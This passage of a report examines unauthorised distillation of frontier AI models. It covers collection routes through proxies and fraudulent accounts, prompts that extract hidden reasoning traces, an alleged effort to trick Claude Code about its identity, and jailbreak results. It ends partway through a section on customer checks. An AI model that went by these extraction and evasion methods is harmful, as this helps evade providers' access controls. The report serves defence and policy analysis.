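# Preventing capability transfer through AI model outputs: customer checks, query monitoring, altered outputs, watermarks and law

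## How a model's answers become another model's training data

Distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models (programs that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) do it routinely. A company has a large, expensive model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model on the answers because the smaller one costs much less to run. This practice is uncontroversial because the company owns both models.

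Disputes begin when the teacher and student models have different owners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. Customers can save these answers and, with enough of them, build a training set. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission for such use, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Unauthorised distillation is distillation that violates the terms of the teacher's provider. US government papers usually call it "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation. A collector is anyone who gathers a provider's outputs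 for this purpose.

### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first writes or gathers prompts that cover the skill the student should acquire, for example several thousand programming problems. Software sends these to the teacher and stores the answers, and the developer throws out the wrong or badly written ones. The developer then fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. This training adjusts the student's internal numbers until the student gives a high probability to the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

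Reuters found examples of this practice among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described a longer procedure. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused many times. Both teams described their methods in papers, so not all training on American models' outputs is covert.

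### What a teacher can supply

In the simplest case the collector has only the finished answer. Let x be the prompt, let y₁ to yₙ be the tokens of the teacher's answer, and let q be the probability that the student gives to each next token. Fine-tuning then lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each answer gives the student one path through the text and no direct information about the alternatives.

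A language model computes a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary before selecting each token of its answer. A developer with access to these probabilities can train a second model, the student, to match the whole distribution by reducing −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v) at each position, where q(v) is the student's probability for v. Each query then also provides information about how likely the unselected tokens were. A company can do this with its own models because it can read everything they compute. An outside customer generally gets only the text or, at most, the probabilities of a few leading tokens.

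A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. It gives the student model a method as well as a result, and in mathematics and programming much of the value is in the method. Providers often hide the trace or show only a summary, so collectors try to recover it by asking the model for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that told the company's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. The reconstructed reasoning may not match the hidden trace, but it can still be used as training text.

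Records of tool use are important training data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by searching, editing files or calling other programs. Each record contains every call, its result and the next step. The customer's own computer often runs the tools, so the provider can hide little of the record.

The last form of supervision is a grade, which a strong model can provide. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts, the strong model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic reported that Claude had been used this way, in grading tasks that came with a written marking scheme. The student may never train on a sentence that Claude wrote, so defences that alter or mark a model's text may not affect it.

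### Permission, and the difference from stolen weights

Unauthorised and permitted distillation are technically the same process. A provider may distil its own model, license a customer to do it, or publish a model under terms that let anyone train on its outputs. The difference is whether the provider has agreed to the distillation, which a prompt does not show. Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic considers it suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

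Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights gets the original model with all its abilities, but must first break into the provider's computers or bribe someone inside. In distillation, a collector uses the model's answers to train a student model, which has its own weights and learns to imitate the teacher only as far as those answers allow. Good network security protects the weights but does not stop distillation, because the collector gets the answers through the same access as any paying customer.

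### How collectors reach the teacher

The simplest way to collect a model's answers is to open an account and ask it questions. But Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and any provider may ban an account it suspects, so many collectors use an intermediary. Cloud platforms offer leading models to their own business customers, and aggregators sell access to many providers' models through one connection. In both cases, the provider may know less about the end user than it would about a direct customer.

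Proxy resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations, pool accounts and issue their own API keys to customers, so the provider sees only the reseller. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that such resellers sell Claude for as little as 10% of the official rate. The customers she lists include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. She argues that Anthropic and the White House were both wrong to describe proxies as a tool of a few laboratories, which she says make up a small part of a much larger trade.

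Researchers have measured the size of that trade but know little about its purpose. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reported that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 GB and downloading about 1.4 GB, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought the volume was consistent with automated querying but could not see the prompts or answers, so it could not confirm distillation. The ratio does little to settle the question, because long inputs with short replies would fit bulk grading and coding assistants that resend a programmer's files at every step equally well.

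A collector can also skip the provider and buy logs of other people's conversations. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers of model access secretly keep customers' data and sell it to model makers for training. Xinhua published the notice as *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026) (roughly, "AI transfer stations: guard against the risks"). The warning carries some weight because the ministry had no evident motive to help American providers, but it didn't name sellers or buyers or say how much data was sold. The ministry also warned that some resellers pass off cheap models as expensive ones, so the logs a collector buys may not come from the model it wanted. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) noted that this is hard to defend against because the people who held those conversations may have been legitimate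 users.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax targeted programming and tool use. Moonshot targeted those as well as data analysis, computer vision and, in a later phase, reasoning traces. DeepSeek's accounts targeted reasoning and grading, and also asked Claude to reword politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

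Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution, based on matching network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors. For DeepSeek, it cited shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and metadata that led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, it said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap, and reported that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

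Metadata that leads to named employees would be strong evidence. A match with a roadmap is weaker evidence, since many customers switch when a better model appears. Outsiders can check neither, because Anthropic published no logs or account lists. The count is also uncertain, because one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic's post did not explain how it separated the two. Anthropic was not a disinterested source, since it also used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

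Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Anthropic gave no duration, but that would be about 22 a day over one month, or seven or eight a day over three months. A programmer using a coding assistant can exceed that in a morning, so a per-account cap low enough to catch the average account among these 24,000 will also catch many paying customers.

A cap still forces a collector to use more accounts. With a lifetime cap of 100 exchanges per account, collecting the same 16 million exchanges would have required 160,000 accounts. Whether that deters anyone depends on the price of an account. Use per account also varied widely. Anthropic attributed Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges to "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of more than 3,400 exchanges per account, and fewer than 600 for the remaining accounts. A cap might therefore have hindered Moonshot's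 campaign but barely affected the others.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's, in a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. It wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid their source, and that the employees had written code to obtain outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI later linked part of another effort, aimed at its models' protected reasoning, to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship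 Chinese SI models* (2026).

### The American advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The table lists the allegations by company. The detail on Z.AI's use of Claude comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

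| Company | Period alleged | American models named | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve entries, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent functions for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Mathematics, software engineering and reinforcement learning for Kimi models |
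| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, other Claude models, Gemini models | Reasoning traces, reinforcement learning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Several Claude 4 and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
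| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces |

The agencies' account of the access routes was similar to Anthropic's but added operational detail. They said companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software sent the requests through another, and collectors checked the quality of the answers to detect whether the provider had tampered with them. The agencies also alleged that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

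The dates in the DeepSeek entry cannot be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that same month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. R1 came out in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve models existed. The agencies may have meant the revised versions of V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but then the end date is wrong. The Moonshot list names one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence for anyone to download, so training on that model's outputs is hard to describe as a breach of access restrictions.

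These errors do not refute the accusation, but they make the lists unreliable as a record of what went into a particular model. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two longest, contain no request counts, traffic logs or sample prompts that a reader could use to correct them. Some of the agencies' evidence is also probably not independent of Anthropic's. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two of the agencies' most specific findings, MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for narrated reasoning. Both had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, though the agencies may also have intelligence of their own.

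The agencies also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. This is a fair warning to journalists, but DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. The agencies gave no estimate of their own.

The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which suggests that the government knew of them but does not allege that it ordered them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed the campaigns. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. They show that officials in Beijing know about the technique, but not whether those officials knew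 of these particular campaigns.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), slightly supports the claim that Moonshot collected from Claude Fable 5, because it mentions one illicit distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. According to Reuters text in ThePrint, Anthropic referred in the report to seven China-based laboratories and described an operation it linked to Alibaba as the largest. Anthropic also named Xiaomi, which is not among the agencies' six.

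### The replies

On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and without legal foundation, and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also complained that some American companies abuse dominant market positions by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements, and that the allegations serve to justify those terms, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington uses the accusation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

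The charge of double standards has some merit, though less than the ministry claimed. Its spokesperson cited American companies that had disclosed training on Chinese models, but many of those models have openly published weights and permissive licences, so the comparison conflates permitted distillation with unauthorised distillation. A closer parallel within the United States is Elon Musk's admission under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, which Engadget reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

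The Chinese position seems to have been softer in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

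None of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture and denied that they came from distillation, VOA reported. That denial covers only the source of the gains, and a company could collect another model's answers on a large scale while owing most of its progress to something else.

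### Where a defender can act

Defenders can intervene at several points between the prompt and the training of a student model. Before granting access, a provider can check who a customer is, who owns the company and what it wants the model for. These checks can cover direct accounts and, if the intermediaries cooperate, access through cloud platforms and aggregators. They do little against the use of purchased logs, because the customer who originally wrote the prompts may have identified themselves truthfully.

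Once an account is open, the provider can monitor its queries for repetition, coordination and unusual volume. It can also withhold the reasoning trace, alter the answer's text so that a student model learns less from it (a step the three agencies recommend for suspected collectors), or add a statistical watermark. Alterations and watermarks remain in the text, so they may still work after a reseller has sold it on.

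After training, a provider can question a suspected student model and look for traces of the teacher model. By then the student has already acquired the capability, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The remaining options are a lawsuit for breach of contract or another legal wrong, or government sanctions. Both require someone to establish who collected the teacher's answers, and a lawsuit also requires a defendant within a court's reach.

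## How much a rival gains from collected answers

Defences cost providers money and inconvenience honest customers, so a provider should first estimate what it would be protecting. What matters is how much better the collected answers make a student than other training data its developer could have obtained. A provider can measure this on its own computers. It takes an openly published model as the student's starting point, called the base model, and scores it on a test. It then fine-tunes that model on a few thousand of its own model's answers and scores it again. If the student scores s₀ before training and s₁ after it, and the teacher scores t, then

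share of the gap closed = (s₁ − s₀) / (t − s₀).

The provider then repeats the training with answers from the best teacher model whose licence allows this use. If the student does nearly as well as it did with the provider's own answers, a rival loses little by being blocked from collecting them.

### What a thousand reasoning traces can do

Very small sets of answers can produce large gains. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

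On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the student's score rose from eight of the 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0%, so the student closed 70% of the gap. The team then raised the student's score to 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, a technique that doesn't use the teacher's answers.

The table compares this result, measured without the trick, to those of other students of the same size. MATH500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

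| Student | Teacher (its AIME score) | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview (50.0) | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0) | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (79.8) | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill | DeepSeek-R1 (79.8) | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

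The number of examples is not the only thing that matters. Sky-T1 was trained on seventeen times as many as s1 and did worse on the mathematics tests. How the examples are selected also matters. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 examples picked at random, it scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,029 examples gave 53.3%, but the test had only 30 problems, so the uncertainty range ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better than training on the 1,000 selected examples.

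The figure of 1,000 is a little misleading for a defender, because the team queried Gemini about 59,000 times before choosing which answers to keep. A more careful collector could test the questions on its own models first and send only the hard ones, which would have cut the queries here by about half.

DeepSeek distilled the R1-Distill students from its own model, which was permitted. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these students outperformed the small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. A company that wants a good small model therefore has a reason to look for a strong teacher model.

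### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

Earlier results were much less encouraging for collectors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens, mainly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, these models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

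The raters had been responding to style. The base model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, while the most heavily trained student did so in 81%. The student had also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone, and raters without expert knowledge missed its errors.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on broad ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 15, but training it on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in the test raised it to 27, which closed 64% of the gap. Using a larger base model also helped far more than adding ChatGPT conversations did.

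By 2025 developers had reasoning traces to train on and much stronger base models, but the explanation for the gains had hardly changed. Gudibande and colleagues thought that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the base model already has. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggested that Qwen's original training had included a great deal of reasoning and that their thousand examples activated it. If so, a company with a weak base model cannot get a strong one by training it on a provider's answers, and the rivals that gain most from those answers are those already close behind.

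### What reinforcement learning adds

A student can also improve without a teacher's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from DeepSeek's V3 base model using only reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This took a lot of computing. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable reasoning examples at the start and further rounds of training afterwards. These additions mostly made the model more usable. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6 to 83.3, while its AIME score barely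 changed, reaching 79.8%.

Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, uses this result to argue the sceptics' case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. On this view, collected answers give the student a "cold start", meaning enough initial skill that some of its attempts succeed and can be rewarded. Beren argues that the large gains then come from the student's own attempts, and that training on another model's text at that stage does harm. If a company lost access to its teacher, it could sample many attempts from its own model and train on the best, or pay human experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do. These methods are slower or more expensive than distillation, but they don't require an American API.

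This argument has two weak points. First, R1-Zero's base model may have learned from model-written text on the public web, a doubt Beren raises about a similar Microsoft model. Training R1-Zero without a teacher's traces therefore does not prove that it learned nothing from other models. Second, automatic rewards need answers that a program can check. Legal writing and customer-service dialogue have no such answers, so a strong model's grades may be more useful there than in mathematics.

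### Separating benchmark gains from broad capability

A student model may score higher on a test because it became more capable, because it had seen similar questions, or because it was lucky. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions whose wording overlapped with the test. This catches copies but not reworded problems, so a safer check uses questions written after the training. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for OpenAI's o1 and 22% for DeepSeek's V3. Memorised questions cannot explain much of R1's gain over V3.

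An evaluator also has to test tasks that the collected answers did not cover, to find out whether the improvement is broad. If a student model trained on mathematics traces improves only at mathematics, the rival has gained a specific skill. It has gained much more if the model also improves at programming, factual knowledge and long tasks. The evaluator should compare every score with that of the student's own base model, because a ranking against other companies' models also reflects differences in size, architecture and computing power.

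### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Nobody outside the accused companies can run that comparison on their models, so independent analysts reason from the amount of data and the timing. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, analyzed Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would make a negligible difference to its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, so he thought this total was enough to improve a model meaningfully, though still not a crucial factor. The total may overstate the training data, since it does not separate Claude's answers from the prompts.

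In August he wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation's effect was shrinking because reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's final performance. He also doubted that laboratories use the strongest American models as graders during that training, since they cost too much and model graders are unreliable. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicted that losing access would set laboratories back only temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data. Lambert and Beren both work on models that use synthetic data, so they have some interest in defending the practice, but their technical point is consistent with DeepSeek's published results.

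The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop it. He did not explain how the government had reached that conclusion (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled from OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

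Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its responses, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (roughly, "White House accuses Chinese creators of the most powerful open AI model, Kimi K3"). Lambert attributes this habit in Chinese models to fine-tuning on Claude's text. The habit is decent evidence that Moonshot's training data included such text, but it does not show which Claude model the text came from, how it got there, or how much it helped. Researchers at the University of Tübingen and three other organisations found that some of K3's reasoning closely resembled that of Claude and GPT models, but said their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*.

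Analysts disagree about how much K3 gained from Fable in particular. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was "somewhat distilled", probably in large part from Fable, but that its size explained many of the gains. Lambert thought Fable probably had no effect, given the timing. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results seemed impossible to explain through distillation alone, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

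Mowshowitz also noted that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. This is evidence against a sudden gain from copying Fable. Distillation may still have contributed substantially, because earlier Chinese models may have benefited from it too, in which case the trend already includes its effect.

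Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which calls for penalties against the laboratories, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any specific laboratory's development. Its author infers from the scale and persistence of the campaigns that the companies find distillation valuable. This inference is reasonable, but companies also spend money on things that help only a little.

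### Whether students lose the teacher's safeguards

American officials also object to distillation on safety grounds. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios wrote that it can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The Just Security article describes extracted capabilities reaching the Chinese military without safety constraints. Neither the memo, as reported, nor the article includes measurements.

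One direct measurement suggests the opposite. Gudibande and colleagues gave their student models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and found them significantly less toxic than their base models. The students had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. But they were trained on ordinary conversations, which presumably included refusals. A collector who asks only for programming solutions gets few refusals, so the result may not apply to a model trained on those solutions.

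In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 without an external filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, compared with 17.6% for V3 and 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1, 36.4% for V3 and 26.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's weakness is serious, but the tests cannot show that distillation from American models caused it, because that distillation is only alleged and reasoning training alone might explain the results.

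With DeepSeek's external filter switched on, R1's rate of unsafe responses under jailbreaks fell to 4.3%. Such filters run outside the model, so a student model cannot acquire them by training on text, and people who download R1's weights do not get them either. To measure the effect of distillation itself, researchers would have to test the same base model before and after training on a teacher's answers, with the filters off both times.

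### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Buying answers is cheap compared with developing a leading model. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation had 500 input tokens at $4 per million and 2,000 output tokens at $20 per million. Each exchange would cost $0.042, and all 16 million would cost $672,000. The token counts and prices are assumptions, not figures from Anthropic's disclosure.

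Agent sessions cost more because the software usually resends the session's history to the model with every call. If the first prompt has *c* tokens, the history grows by *a* tokens per call and the session has *n* calls, the total input is *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With *c* = 5,000, *a* = 2,000 and *n* = 40, that is 1.76 million tokens. The table assumes 500 output tokens per call in an agent session.

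| What one exchange is assumed to be | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short question with a reasoned answer | 500 | 2,000 | $0.042 | $672,000 |
| A programming request with long files | 18,000 | 2,000 | $0.112 | $1.8 million |
| An average call in a 40-call session | 44,000 | 500 | $0.186 | $3.0 million |
| A whole 40-call session | 1.76 million | 20,000 | $7.44 | $119 million |

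So the cost depends mostly on what counts as an exchange. Discounts for repeated input would lower the figures for agent sessions, and at the 10% rate that some proxy resellers charge, the basic estimate falls to about $67,000. A set as large as R1-Distill's 800,000 examples, at an assumed 10,000 output tokens each, would cost about $162,000 at full price. These sums would not deter a well-funded laboratory, which would probably spend more on the surrounding work than on the answers themselves. Lambert says obtaining good prompts is often the hardest part, especially when they need a working environment where an agent can act.

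### Which outputs to protect first

Providers should first protect answers that teach a checkable skill and have no good substitute. These probably include complete records of long agent tasks and detailed reasoning in fields where the provider's model is well ahead. Lambert gives the example of research-level physics, where American models lead and a modest set of their answers could give a rival a starting point for reinforcement learning.

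Mathematics traces of the kind used in s1 were valuable in early 2025, but a rival can now get good ones from openly published models, so hiding them achieves less. Grades deserve protection mainly in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Ordinary conversation is the lowest priority, because it mostly transfers style and people already post large amounts of it online. A thousand well-chosen traces can be enough, so a defence for the most valuable outputs has to work against small collections as well as campaigns of millions of exchanges.

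## Checking who the customer is

A model provider can try to keep valuable answers from a rival by finding out who its customers are. Banks verify a client's identity, ownership and purpose before or during service, which they call a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A model provider can use the same check to refuse known competitors. The check also makes it harder for someone collecting answers to replace accounts that the provider closes. But it doesn't show how a customer uses the answers.

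### Deciding when to ask

The simplest policy is to check everyone at sign-up. Collectors then can't avoid the check by staying under a threshold, but the provider has to ask every student and hobbyist for identification to stop a few companies. The alternative is to check customers only after a trigger, such as a request for a particular model, heavy use or a suspicious sign.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a process that unlocked advanced models for customers who showed a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Tying identity checks to particular models works well if the provider knows which outputs a rival most wants, but it also affects ordinary programmers who want the same outputs.

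Anthropic's triggers for identity checks are broader. Its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. Vague triggers are hard for a collector to avoid, but they also leave honest customers unsure why they have to show a passport. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the sign-up routes that people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited most.

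A spending threshold would have missed most of the accounts in Anthropic's February accusation, though it looks fairer because it leaves small users alone. At the prices assumed earlier, the average account would have spent $28 over the whole campaign if the exchanges were short questions, or $124 if they were calls in long agent sessions. A check that starts at $500 a month would not have applied to the average account in either case. A threshold can work only if the provider combines the spending of accounts that appear to belong to the same customer.

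### Collecting the evidence

A working payment card is weak evidence of identity, because anyone can pay for someone else's account. But asking for one takes no extra effort from the customer, and a card that pays for fifty accounts is a reason to investigate.

A government identity document ties the account to one person. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires the physical document, rejects scans and screenshots, and may also require a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Without this limit, one willing person could verify any number of accounts.

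OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address and, in some cases, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. It also asks what the business does or how it intends to use the service. It may check these details against official registration or tax records. Anthropic asks for the company's name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's identity document.

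Registration proves that a company exists but not who controls it. To find that out, a provider needs to know the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, perhaps through several other companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the owners' names among the things a business should have ready. Both may look for the names elsewhere, but many countries keep no public register of owners, so a provider that doesn't ask will often not find out.

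It's worth asking customers what they plan to use the model for, even though they can easily invent an answer, because the provider can later compare it with the account's traffic. If a company said it was building a customer-service assistant and then sends 50,000 competition mathematics problems, the provider has reason to ask for an explanation.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which keeps users' identity documents and selfies on its own systems. Anthropic says it can view them there, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them or train models on them. This limits what a break-in at Anthropic would expose, but users still take a risk by handing over the documents.

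### Screening names and owners

The provider then compares the customer's details with government lists and with its own records of closed accounts. Some of these lists prohibit sales, but others serve only as warnings. The Pentagon's 1260H list names companies that the United States believes have ties to the Chinese military. It restricts the Defense Department's own purchasing but does not stop an AI provider from selling to those companies, so refusing them all is the provider's own commercial decision. Alibaba is on the list and is challenging its designation in an American court as "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

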